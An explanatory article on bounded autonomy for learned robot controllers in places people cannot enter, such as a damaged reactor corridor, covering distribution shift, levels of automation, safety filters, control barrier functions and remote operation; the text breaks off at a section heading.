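# Bounded autonomy for learned robot control in places people cannot safely enter

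## The problem and its terms

Under bounded autonomy, a robot chooses its own actions within limits on place, speed, force, time or task, and something other than its learned controller enforces those limits. A learned controller is a program, trained on data or simulated trials, that turns sensor readings into robot actions. Such controllers now keep four-legged robots upright on stairs and guide robot arms to objects, but their behaviour on unfamiliar ground is hard to predict. This is a nuisance in a laboratory, but it is more serious in a damaged reactor, under an ice shelf, in a collapsed tunnel or on another planet, where nobody can follow the robot to put things right.

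A job in a reactor building after an accident illustrates most of the difficulty. A four-legged robot with an arm has to enter a contaminated, unmapped corridor, find a particular valve, turn it if the operators agree, and walk back out. Legs suit the building because they can manage stairs, grating and narrow passages (*Language-Guided Grasping under Partial Observation for Mobile Manipulation in Field Inspection*, 2026). The operators communicate with the robot from a safe distance over a radio link that will drop out.

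### Why the usual remedies fail

*Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a German emergency team used a tracked robot after a fire at a chemical plant in November 2024. Responders had found an explosive, shock-sensitive gas in a damaged vessel and kept everyone about 200 metres away. The robot had to turn a valve by at least 45 degrees to let inert gas in, and it succeeded. Operators steered it by hand throughout, using its three built-in cameras. This required a steady radio link, which they maintained with two repeaters on nearby roofs. The fire brigade tried to get a second view by flying a drone indoors, but broke off the flight because the signal did not penetrate the building. The team also did without its own box of sensors and driving aids, which relied on Wi-Fi and had no protection against corrosive air.

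Most robot safety practice assumes that a person is within reach. A worker beside a factory robot can press a stop button, and an engineer testing a walking robot can catch it or set it back on its feet. In the corridor, if the robot falls and cannot get up, the job ends and the robot stays there, where it may block the only route for whatever goes in next. It also becomes waste, though robots are meant to reduce the waste from human entries. In Robohub's *Dr Rustam Stolkin and robots that learn* (2017), Stolkin, a roboticist at the University of Birmingham, said the suits, gloves and respirators from those entries fill more than ten containers for every container of primary nuclear waste. Even a robot that walks out may carry contamination with it. Boston Dynamics' *Enhancing Nuclear Radiation Operations with Spot* describes a sealed PVC suit that addresses this risk for the company's four-legged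 robot, Spot.

A robot sent in after an accident may also lack a map. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) describes a nuclear inspection in which the robot has a detailed map of inspection points and a charger just outside the room, and radiation levels are stable. Those assumptions are reasonable for a routine inspection, but after an accident a plant may remain in an unknown physical and radiological state, as *Coverage First Next Best View for Inspection of Cluttered Pipe Networks* (2026) notes. Boston Dynamics' *Spot in Fukushima Daiichi* mentions rooms there that nobody had opened since the 2011 accident.

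Stopping is not always safe either. A legged robot that freezes halfway through a step falls over. A robot that stands still keeps draining its battery, and its electronics keep absorbing radiation. If they tolerate a total dose D and the dose rate at that spot is r, the robot can stay there for D/r hours. A current carries off an underwater vehicle that has cut its thrusters. Someone therefore has to work out in advance where stopping is safe and where it is harmful.

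### How engineers train a controller

Legged robots mostly learn to walk by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program tries actions, a scoring rule rewards progress and penalises falls, and training adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. This takes so many trials that a real robot would break during training. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) gives this as the reason for training in simulation, but notes that sensor noise or an unrealistic simulator can make the program perform poorly on the real robot.

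Controllers can be trained quickly in simulation. NVIDIA reports training a walking controller for Spot in about four hours on one graphics card and then running it on the physical robot. Learned controllers can also outperform hand-built ones. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) reports speeds above 5.2 metres a second, more than three times the maximum of the robot's standard controller. Manufacturers then look for faults that simulation missed. According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, a fleet of test robots walks for more than 2,000 hours a week, and engineers recreate its falls in simulation for retraining. Learning from falls in this way helps only if the robot can make another attempt.

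In imitation learning, a program learns from demonstrations. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains it to reproduce what the demonstrator did at each sensor reading. Imitation learning can need very little data. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) used at most two five-second recordings per task, all from flat indoor ground. With behaviour cloning, however, a small error puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too. In the same paper, behaviour cloning deteriorated quickly as the ground grew rougher, while the paper's own method tolerated more roughness and also worked on real bricks and grass.

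*Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) defines a vision-language-action model as one that takes in camera images, a language instruction and the robot's state, and outputs physical actions. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on robot demonstrations. The corridor robot might well combine the methods, using a controller trained by reinforcement learning to move its legs and a vision-language-action model to move its arm when instructed to grip the red handwheel.

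### Why good test results do not settle the matter

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a controller's training and those it meets in use. A high test score is a weak guarantee of success after such a shift. Let s(e) be the probability that the controller succeeds in surroundings e. The test score is the average of s over the test surroundings, which occur with frequencies P. The success rate in the corridor is the average of s over surroundings with different frequencies, Q. The two averages can differ by as much as the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same group of surroundings. If that distance is 0.5, a test score of 95% guarantees a success rate of only 45% in the corridor, and if it is 0.95, the score guarantees nothing. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* measures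 related distances between simulated and real data and uses them to tune the simulator. But this requires data from the real place, and nobody has any from the corridor until a robot has been inside.

A controller may do much better than the guaranteed worst case, but experiments suggest that current vision-language-action models often do not. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered one condition at a time in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. In the bad cases, modest changes in the camera's position or the arm's starting pose cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%. One model, π0, fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when only the starting pose changed. When the instruction asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the models still tended to go for the soup. The equivalent failure in the corridor would be an arm that reaches for the first valve after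 the operator has named a second.

Newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them under 22 disturbances, each at three strengths. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% under normal conditions and from about 40% to 63% under disturbance. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to an average of a third of a model's normal rate, and delayed commands reduced it to just under half. In the corridor, dust would obstruct the camera in much the same way, and a poor radio link would delay commands, at least if the model runs at the operators' end. Success under normal conditions did not reliably predict which models would do better under disturbance. One model fell from 95% to 49.7%, while another fell from 94% to only 58.3%.

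These are simulated tabletop tasks with one disturbance at a time, so the percentages do not transfer to a reactor building. Some evidence points the other way. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model with extra pre-training reached 90% on two real-robot tasks with objects new to it, while a model without the extra pre-training reached 73% and 65%, though the number of trials was small. *Colosseum V2* (2026) finds that generalisation remains limited, but also reports that trends in its simulated tests matched those on real hardware.

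Simulated and real results match less reliably for legs. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two versions of a walking controller. The version that coped with harder terrain in simulation failed all five attempts at a real course of two platforms and a steep ramp down. Control delay may partly explain this, since a simulated delay of 20 milliseconds nearly tripled that version's speed error and raised the other's by about a third. Five attempts are a small sample, but *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) also describes the available ways of evaluating walking controllers as limited. This uncertainty matters for the corridor robot, which has to walk before it can use its arm.

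### Who is in control, and when

In teleoperation, a person directly commands the robot's movements from a distance. This remains common in nuclear work. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes a trial in which software translated an operator's hand movements into commands for the arm of a Spot robot. In supervisory control, the person sets goals and limits, watches the robot work within them, and intervenes when necessary. A single task can combine the two. In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), software brings a legged robot's gripper to a valve, and the operator then turns the valve.

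The level of automation is how sensing, deciding and acting are divided between machine and person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5 it carries out the action if the person approves, and at level 6 it tells the person in time to stop it. At level 7 it does the whole job and reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only when asked, and at level 9 it reports only if its program determines that it should. At level 10 the program also determines whether to do the job at all.

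At levels 1 to 5, the robot needs a message from the operator before it acts. Level 6 is dangerous over an unreliable radio link because the robot acts unless the operator objects, and an outage would block the objection. When the link is down, the robot must either wait, with the consequences described above, or work at level 7 or higher. The operators therefore have to decide beforehand which actions the robot may take alone. Walking back over ground it has already crossed is a plausible candidate, while turning the valve can stay at level 5.

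A single number for the whole robot thus hides the decisions that matter, and the scale has been criticized for giving designers little help. Sheridan replies in his later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and was never a design guide. Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a system can have much of both. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such frameworks help at all with highly automated systems. The supervisor's position is awkward in any case. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

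### Where limits can go

Six kinds of limit apply to the corridor robot. The values below are illustrative.

| Limit on | In the corridor | What enforcement depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Place | No more than 15 metres beyond the last point with radio contact | A position estimate that works without a map |
| Speed | A slow walk on grating and stairs | Motion sensing that survives slipping feet |
| Force | A ceiling on the torque at the valve | A force sensor in the wrist, or reliable motor readings |
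| Time | Return while the battery still covers the way back and a reserve | A battery gauge and an estimate of the cost of returning |
| Task | Walking, looking and gripping the valve, but no cutting and no opening of doors | A program that blocks every other command |
| Permission to continue | A halt at the valve until an operator confirms that it is the right one | A working link, or a defined check on board |

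Each limit needs something to enforce it. The safe set is the collection of robot states from which a known controller can keep the robot out of harm indefinitely. A safety filter, also called runtime assurance, checks each action the learned controller proposes and corrects or replaces any that would take the robot out of that set. A simple, well-understood fallback controller takes over when the filter overrides the learned one. Permission to continue applies to a staged task, which is a job divided into steps, each with entry conditions, permitted actions, a check at the end and a way back. A hold point is a point in the task where work stops until a person or a defined check releases the next step. A failure detector is a program that assesses during the task whether the learned controller is failing or about to fail.

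Failures are likely to start with the items in the right-hand column of the table. A limit on where the robot may go does nothing if its position estimate has drifted by ten metres, and the same faulty reading can cause errors in both the learned controller and the component meant to restrain it.

### Three harms that need different bounds

Lichtenfeld and colleagues warn that software failures could damage "the robot, mission site, or bystanders". Adding mission failure and grouping people with their surroundings gives three harms to distinguish: damage to the robot, harm to people or their surroundings, and failure of the mission. The team at the chemical plant faced all three. A dropped tool could have set off an explosion, so the team fixed the tool firmly to the gripper. A rehearsal on a similar valve showed that the robot might tip over while reaching, which would have ended the mission,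 so the plant's locksmiths built an extension for the arm. The corrosive surroundings damaged the robot's seals and tracks, and the team accepted this damage and replaced the parts.

A limit that guards against one harm can worsen another. A low torque limit protects a corroded pipe from breaking and releasing its contents, but may leave a stiff valve unturned. Bringing the robot back early protects its electronics but cuts the search short. Losing the robot can also do more than cost its owners money. In a corridor with only one entrance, a disabled robot may obstruct every later mission, and its battery or leaking hydraulic fluid may add to the hazard. It therefore seems sensible to make limits that protect people and surroundings absolute, and to let operators choose between completing the mission and protecting the robot only after they have considered where a disabled robot would come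 to rest.

Several kinds of evidence can help set such limits, but each is incomplete. A proof can establish that a safety filter keeps a robot in its safe set if the mathematical model of the robot and the ground is right. Experiments on operators measure how well people notice and correct a failing robot. Experiments on controllers, mostly in laboratories, measure how often staged tasks, failure detectors and recovery work. Formal checks, simulation and test counts before entry cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Field trials and competitions add unfamiliar ground, but usually with people near enough to fetch the robot. Operating records from Mars and from nuclear sites come from places without that help, but largely from robots under close human direction, so they are weaker evidence about learned controllers. Reports of lost robots show where limits were absent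 or failed, but do not show how many missions went well. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place, and it has to draw on all of these sources.

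## Proofs that a learned controller stays within limits

A proof about a safety filter depends on an accurate model of the robot and the ground, a good estimate of the robot's position, a correct list of obstacles and a fallback controller that is itself safe. The approach is attractive because the proof does not depend on the learned controller. Neural-network verification tries to prove things about the learned controller itself, but such networks are often too complex for it to succeed. With a filter, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the proof gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after retraining. The difficulty is instead in meeting the proof's conditions, all of which are in doubt in an unmapped corridor.

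### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha set out the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but prevent it from changing, adding or deleting items. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore always sorted correctly, and it is ready sooner when the fast program works.

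A robot's action is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to allow an action of uncertain quality if the fallback controller could still handle the resulting state. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's, which had by then been in use for more than 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

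In the corridor, a filter of this kind would repeat four steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as walking forward at 1 metre a second.
2. A monitor predicts the robot's state one step later.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could keep the robot out of harm from there.
4. A switching rule sends the proposed action to the motors if the check succeeds, and the fallback controller's action if it fails.

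Designers also need a rule for handing control back to the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that return control as soon as the danger has passed, which can make the robot alternate rapidly between controllers and wear out its motors. Other filters keep control until a release condition is met, such as an operator's approval. In the corridor, waiting for approval could leave the robot standing for as long as the radio link is down.

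The best-known success of this architecture involved a human pilot instead of a learned controller. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had one simple fallback manoeuvre and a digital map of the terrain, but a robot entering the corridor has no equivalent of that map.

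Sha also requires that faults in the unverified program cannot corrupt the filter or the fallback controller, and that the fallback controller runs on time. Developers can check such properties formally before entry, as in the Safe-ROS architecture for robot software, but a correctly coded filter will still fail if its information about the floor is wrong.

### Safe sets

A system can be within its limits now and still be unable to avoid harm later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment, from the smaller safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can also avoid breaking a rule later.

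The property that a proof has to establish is forward invariance: a robot that starts in the set stays in it at all later times. A simple case needs only a few lines. Let the robot be at distance d from a hole, moving towards it at speed v, and let b be the deceleration it can achieve. It needs v²/(2b) metres to brake, so define

h = d − v²/(2b).

The robot can stop in time exactly when h ≥ 0. Under full braking, d and the braking distance both shrink at rate v, so h stays constant until the robot has stopped. If h ≥ 0 when braking begins, it therefore stays so, which means the fallback controller "brake fully" makes the set h ≥ 0 forward invariant.

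The result depends on b. With weaker brakes, the same h defines a smaller set, and a robot whose controller assumes the stronger brakes may already be outside it.

### Control barrier functions

A switch waits until the last permissible moment and then brakes hard. Control barrier functions allow a gentler intervention. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant (or, more generally, αh is replaced by an increasing function of h that is zero at zero). Far from danger h is large, so the robot may approach quickly. As h falls towards zero, so does the permitted rate of approach. It follows that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which is never negative if h(0) was not.

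Many actions may satisfy the condition. The filter chooses the action u closest to the learned controller's proposal by solving a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_learned‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the limits of the motors.

If the proposal already satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged. For robots whose equations of motion are linear in the control, enforcing the condition is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that a small computer can solve quickly.

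Suppose the filter corrects only the robot's forward speed, v, and h is the distance to the hole. The condition becomes v ≤ αh. If α is 0.5 per second, the limit is 2 metres a second when the hole is 4 metres away, so the filter allows a proposed speed of 1 metre a second. The robot begins to slow 2 metres from the hole, and at 1 metre the filter has reduced its speed to 0.5 metres a second. Following the limit requires a deceleration of αv, which is 0.5 m/s² when the robot begins to slow.

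The calculation always gives a permitted speed, but the robot may be unable to slow down that quickly. Hobbs and colleagues therefore also require that, from every state in the set, some action within the robot's physical limits satisfies the condition. Finding an h with this property is the hard part of the method, especially for a legged robot.

### What the calculations cost

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set, so an engineer does not have to guess it. The method treats the problem as a game between a controller that tries to avoid harm and a disturbance, such as a gust or a slipping foot, that can take the worst possible value within stated bounds. For each starting state, it calculates how close the robot comes to harm if both sides play optimally. The states from which the controller can avoid harm form the largest safe set that the model and the bounds allow.

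This is usually done on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, used only two variables, the height and vertical speed of a small quadrotor. Recomputing the safe set from new flight data took about two seconds, and the result went into a table that the filter could read almost instantly. They note that the method scales poorly, although splitting a system into loosely connected parts can help.

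A four-legged robot has far too many variables for a simple grid. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) uses 36 to describe the Unitree Go2, a small commercial model. One response is to train a neural network to approximate the answer. *FAITH* (2026) does this for a humanoid with 29 joints, but learning errors and other approximations leave the controller without a formal guarantee. The filter is then itself learned, so its reliability must again be judged by testing.

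A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set in advance. The filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) searches at each moment for a sequence of N actions that starts as close as possible to the learned controller's proposal, respects every limit along the way, and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still on firm floor. The robot carries out the first action and the search starts again. If a search fails, the robot follows the rest of the last successful plan. The proof uses this fallback to show that the robot always has a route to safety, as long as the first search succeeds and the model is exact. A second version allows for an uncertain model and keeps the robot safe with a chosen probability. The paper demonstrates the approach on a simulated pendulum.

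During operation, the robot has to solve a planning problem at every step. Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments*, argue that this becomes too slow for a robot's own computer when each of the many points in a laser scan adds a constraint. They instead use barrier functions and merge the conditions for all the points into one smooth function, which is non-negative only if every condition holds. The optimisation then has a single safety constraint, however dense the scan is.

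In *Layered Safety* (2026), a Go2 robot with two onboard laser scanners had to avoid one, two or three balls rolled towards it. A predictive filter alone interfered little with the robot's intended motion but failed because it updated too slowly. A fast filter alone was more robust but interfered more. Running the predictive filter above the fast one gave the highest success rates in every scenario.

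An intermediate option is to simulate the fallback controller forward from the current state and check that it reaches a safe state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods that do this: backup control barrier functions, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such a filter adapts easily to a changed model, since only the simulation needs new values, but that its predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead it simulates.

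| Method | Work before entry | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Find h and prove that a feasible action always exists | One small quadratic program |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Solve a game on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables | Look up a table |
| Predictive safety filter | Find a small final safe set and a model | Plan N steps ahead |
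| Simulated fallback | Choose a fallback controller and a small final safe set | Simulate the fallback controller |

### Training behind a filter

Developers can also use a filter while the controller is still learning, a method called shielded reinforcement learning. The usual alternative is penalties in the scoring rule, but Hobbs and colleagues object that the right penalty is hard to choose and guarantees nothing once the robot is in use.

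Fisac and colleagues released their quadrotor in mid-air with a learning controller whose settings were all zero, so it began to fall. The filter commanded full thrust near the floor and stopped the fall. After about 40 seconds the controller could climb by itself, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the intended path. The filter's interventions also slowed the learning, because data recorded while it was in charge contained little information about what the controller's own commands would have done.

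In *FAITH*, the controller's reward reflects only the task and the filter handles safety, so the two aims don't compete during training. The filter must also run when the controller is used in the corridor, because the reward did not discourage the actions that the filter blocked.

### A hole in the corridor floor

The corridor robot walks at 1 metre a second towards a hole. Its sensors, computer and motors together take 0.2 seconds to respond, and on a dry floor it can brake at 0.5 m/s². With delay τ, the stopping distance is

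s = vτ + v²/(2b).

The robot covers 0.2 metres before it begins to slow and another 1.0 metre while braking, or 1.2 metres in total. A filter with these values starts to intervene 1.2 metres from the edge, and the proof is correct.

If water on the floor halves the braking deceleration to 0.25 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 2.0 metres and the total stopping distance rises to 2.2 metres. The filter still triggers braking only when the hole is 1.2 metres away, so the robot reaches the edge at about 0.7 metres a second and falls in. Better sensors would not have prevented this, because the filter already had the hole's location but used the wrong value of b.

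Even with the corrected value, the robot cannot stop before the hole if its sensors reach only 2 metres ahead, because it needs 2.2 metres even if it brakes as soon as the hole appears. It must approach more slowly. Setting s to 2 metres and b to 0.25 gives a maximum speed of about 0.95 metres a second. If dust reduces the sensor range to half a metre, the maximum falls to 0.45 metres a second.

The speed limit must therefore be derived from the sensors' range and the worst braking the floor might allow. The remaining question is how to know the worst-case braking, or trust the sensor range, in a place no one has visited.

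### Model error on an unknown floor

All these proofs can allow for an imperfect model if someone can bound its error. A robust barrier function must satisfy its condition for every disturbance within the bound. If the possible disturbances form a shape with flat sides and corners, the filter only has to check the corners, so the extra computation is modest. But a bound that is too small invalidates the proof without warning.

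*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a hardware test close to the wet-floor case. A Go2 had to cross a course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide at 1 metre a second, over a sideways-sloping wooden ramp covered in slippery plates. The robot consistently slid out of its permitted area, both with no filter and with an ordinary barrier filter that assumed no disturbance. With a filter that accounted for measured disturbances, it succeeded in four runs out of five.

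Five runs are too few to establish a success rate. With four successes, the 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 99%. The larger problem for the corridor is that the measurements came from 5,000 control steps on the course itself. An emergency team cannot collect such measurements in the corridor before first entering it. The team could measure slip on wet steel and wet concrete elsewhere and use the worst result as its bound, but oil or loose debris might cause more slip.

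Predictive filters have the same weakness. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that minor deviations from the model can leave such a filter unable to find a permitted plan. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and guides the system back towards states where the original filter works. This helps if the robot has drifted slightly over a speed limit, but it cannot recover a robot that has fallen to the bottom of a hole.

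### Position and perception

The proofs usually assume the robot's state is known. In Fisac and colleagues' experiments, cameras around the room measured it, and a laptop ran the safety calculations and communicated with the quadrotor by radio. A corridor robot has to measure its state and run the calculations using only onboard equipment.

Long, uniform corridors make it particularly hard for a robot to estimate its position, because one stretch resembles the next. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues note that the estimate can jump abruptly as a result. Their filter relies less on this estimate because it works from the latest laser scan, which gives each obstacle's position relative to the robot's body. It also represents the robot's outline as an ellipse instead of a circle, so a long, narrow robot can pass through a narrow gap. They report that the filter worked reliably on a four-legged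 robot in underground field tests that included narrow corridors, moving obstacles, unsafe commands and sudden jumps in the position estimate.

This is direct evidence that a filter can tolerate a bad map position. It does not settle the wet-floor problem, because the proof assumes that a lower-level controller makes the robot move at the speed the filter commands, and a sliding robot does not move at that speed.

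Small violations also occur in otherwise successful tests. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a delivery robot that avoided pedestrians using its own laser scanner and stereo cameras. Its barrier value briefly went negative, which the proof rules out, because of noise and differences between the model and the robot. A physical buffer that the designers had included around each obstacle prevented a collision. A buffer is a sensible precaution, but for the corridor someone has to choose its size before measuring the errors it must absorb.

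When a neural network detects the obstacles, distribution shift can affect the filter as well as the controller. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) estimates the network's uncertainty and adapts the filter to it. In tests on a small racing car and a four-legged robot, the network had to detect a single stationary obstacle with a simple shape, such as a cube or sphere. Detecting obstacles in a corridor full of pipes and fallen insulation is much harder. Learned failure detectors might provide another warning, but they too can miss unfamiliar failures.

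### Space that no sensor has covered

A proof covers only the obstacles included in the filter's input. A designer can close part of this gap by treating all unseen space as forbidden. The robot must then be able to stop within the area its sensors have shown to be clear, which is the rule behind the limit of 0.95 metres a second. Wabersich and Zeilinger's simpler filter applies a similar idea to the model, allowing only plans that stay within states where the model is reliable.

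The rule works only if the software distinguishes "clear" from "no reading". A laser scanner receives no reflection from open space, but it may also receive none from still water or a shiny surface. If the software counts missing readings as clear, the robot will walk into the places where it has the least data.

Holes are especially difficult because many filters respond to points that stick up. In *FAITH*, a humanoid receives laser scans ten times a second. Software removes the ground points, divides the surroundings into 64 sectors and keeps the nearest remaining point in each. This is a reasonable way to avoid boxes, the obstacles used in the demonstration, but a hole would leave no point to keep, so its sector would look empty. *FAITH* also reports no safety statistics for its hardware runs and no measurements of the effect of sensor noise and delay.

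Cameras also have trouble detecting holes. A camera half a metre above the floor and 2 metres from a hole 30 centimetres wide can see only the top 7.5 centimetres of the far wall, so the hole may look much like a puddle or a dark stain. Other hazards have no visible shape. Corroded grating can look sound but give way under a foot, and radiation does not appear in a depth map.

Each of these hazards needs its own measurement and limit. A radiation detector could be used to stop the robot from entering a stronger field, and the robot could press a foot on grating before putting its weight there. A filter that has only a camera can stay within every limit its proof covers and still let the robot walk onto a floor that collapses.

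### When stopping is not a safe fallback

The hole example assumed that a stationary robot is safe. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this assumption often doesn't hold for other vehicles. A fixed-wing aircraft needs room to circle while it waits, and a spacecraft needs an orbit that stays clear of its neighbour. In one of their examples, the spacecraft's state includes its remaining fuel, so a manoeuvre that avoids a collision but empties the tank does not count as safe.

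The corridor robot's state should likewise include remaining battery charge and accumulated radiation dose. Its fallback controller might have to walk the robot back to a spot with a low dose rate, so each step forward must leave enough charge and dose allowance for the return. If falling debris could block the route, the proof also needs an assumption about that, which may be impossible to defend.

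Some movements cannot be stopped safely partway through. *Winning a Won Game* compares three safety filters on a Go2 robot jumping across a gap, with 1,000 simulated attempts for each. A filter designed only to avoid failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. One designed to reach the far side while avoiding failure often got it across, but the robot could fall while landing or steadying itself. The proposed filter also required the robot to remain safe after landing, and it had a significantly higher success rate than the other two. The team reproduced a successful jump on the physical robot. For a first entry into a reactor building, though, it is probably sounder to forbid jumps, since the filter's output depends on the distance across and the grip on the other side.

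Contact with the valve also changes which actions are safe. Hobbs and colleagues warn against sudden fallback manoeuvres while a robot is attached to something else. If the gripper is holding the handwheel when the filter intervenes, stepping backwards could break a corroded pipe. The fallback controller has to release the wheel first, or hold still if it can't.

### Caution and the robot that will not move

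Every precaution so far makes the safe set smaller. Critics of safety filters can reasonably object that on unknown ground the set will shrink until the robot cannot move. In the corridor example, suppose engineers estimate the braking at 0.5 m/s², but the estimate could be off by up to e. The filter can then assume braking of only 0.5 − e. With 2 metres of sensor range, the maximum speed is 1.3 metres a second if e is zero, 0.95 if it is 0.25, and 0.6 if it is 0.4. If e is 0.5, the guaranteed braking is zero and the robot must stay still.

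People may also be tempted to switch off a protection system that is too cautious. In a study during development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. Its developers therefore measured when pilots would have pulled up and set the system to act later. Operators whose robot keeps halting in an empty corridor may likewise switch off its protection.

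Fisac and colleagues reply that the error bound need not stay at its initial, pessimistic value. Their quadrotor began with a bound of ±1.5 m/s² on unexplained acceleration. After ten seconds of flight, the software calculated a new bound and a new safe set from the measurements, but this set was too permissive. A separate check compared each new measurement with the bound and, as confidence in the bound fell, made the quadrotor climb away from the floor. A bound based on 20 seconds of data then produced a set larger than the original but smaller than the permissive one, and the flight continued without further interventions of this kind.

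Another experiment used a fan that the model did not include. The quadrotor retreated from the disturbed air when it had the confidence check, but without the check the disturbance could drive it into the ground despite its safety filter. The check may matter more for the corridor than the learning does, because it lets the filter respond to evidence that its assumptions are wrong.

The reply is persuasive for a vehicle that keeps returning to the same conditions. The quadrotor moved repeatedly between the same heights, and its unexplained acceleration was measurable throughout the flight. The corridor robot, however, keeps moving onto new floor, and it learns how well it can brake mainly by braking. The method also assumes that the disturbance changes smoothly from one state to the next, which is not true at the edge of an oil patch. A practical compromise would be to make short test stops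 every metre or so, raise the speed limit gradually, and lower it again at the first slip. The robot should not use measurements from dry concrete near the entrance to raise the limit for a stretch that looks different or that its sensors cannot make out.

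## Experiments on people who operate robots from a distance

When a safety filter stops the corridor robot at the edge of a hole, an operator watching through a camera and a radio link usually has to decide what it does next. Experiments since the 1960s have found that operators work slowly and tire if they command every movement, especially over a slow link. If they leave the work to the robot, they can lose track of it and respond badly when it fails.

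### Moving, waiting and moving again

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between the control that an operator moved and the remote arm that copied it. Without being told to, most operators made a movement, waited to see the result, and then made the next one. Waiting is sensible because an operator who keeps correcting during the delay is reacting to an old picture and will probably overshoot.

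Ferrell could predict completion times accurately from data taken without any delay. In simplified form,

T = T₀ + Nτ,

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits and τ is the round-trip delay. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so 20 corrections add 52 seconds of waiting. With a 20-minute round trip, which is typical of Mars, they add 6.7 hours, and this is one reason why teams plan a rover's work a day at a time. Precise positioning suffers most because it needs the most corrections.

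The delay in a reactor building should be much shorter. At a tenth of a second, 20 corrections add only two seconds. Outages matter more, since an operator who loses the picture for ten minutes after a movement can't see the result until it returns. Moving and waiting also works only if the machine stays still during the wait, as an arm bolted to a bench does. A legged robot has to balance continuously, which only an onboard controller can do.

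Operators are also poorly suited to stopping a robot in an emergency. The robot in the earlier hole example needed 1.2 metres to stop on a dry floor. If a person has to send the stop command, the link might add half a second of delay and the person's reaction another second. At 1 metre a second, that increases the stopping distance to 2.7 metres, which is further than the robot's sensors could see.

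*Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) considers manipulators that would work on the Moon and beyond on command from Earth. With supervisory control, a computer beside the arm makes the small corrections, so the operator waits out the signal delay only once per goal, such as gripping a handwheel. If five goals replace 20 corrections, the total wait falls from 52 seconds to 13 on the Moon, and from 6.7 hours to 1.7 on Mars.

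Early tests supported supervisory control. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, built a system with three increasingly automatic levels of supervisory control and found an advantage both with no delay and with a 3-second delay. A preliminary evaluation, *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, which has the same title as Ferrell and Sheridan's article, found that operators finished tasks sooner under supervisory control and preferred it to manual control. But the time saved depends on the remote program completing each step correctly. If the robot grips the wrong handwheel, the operator finds out only afterward.

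### Force feedback over a slow link

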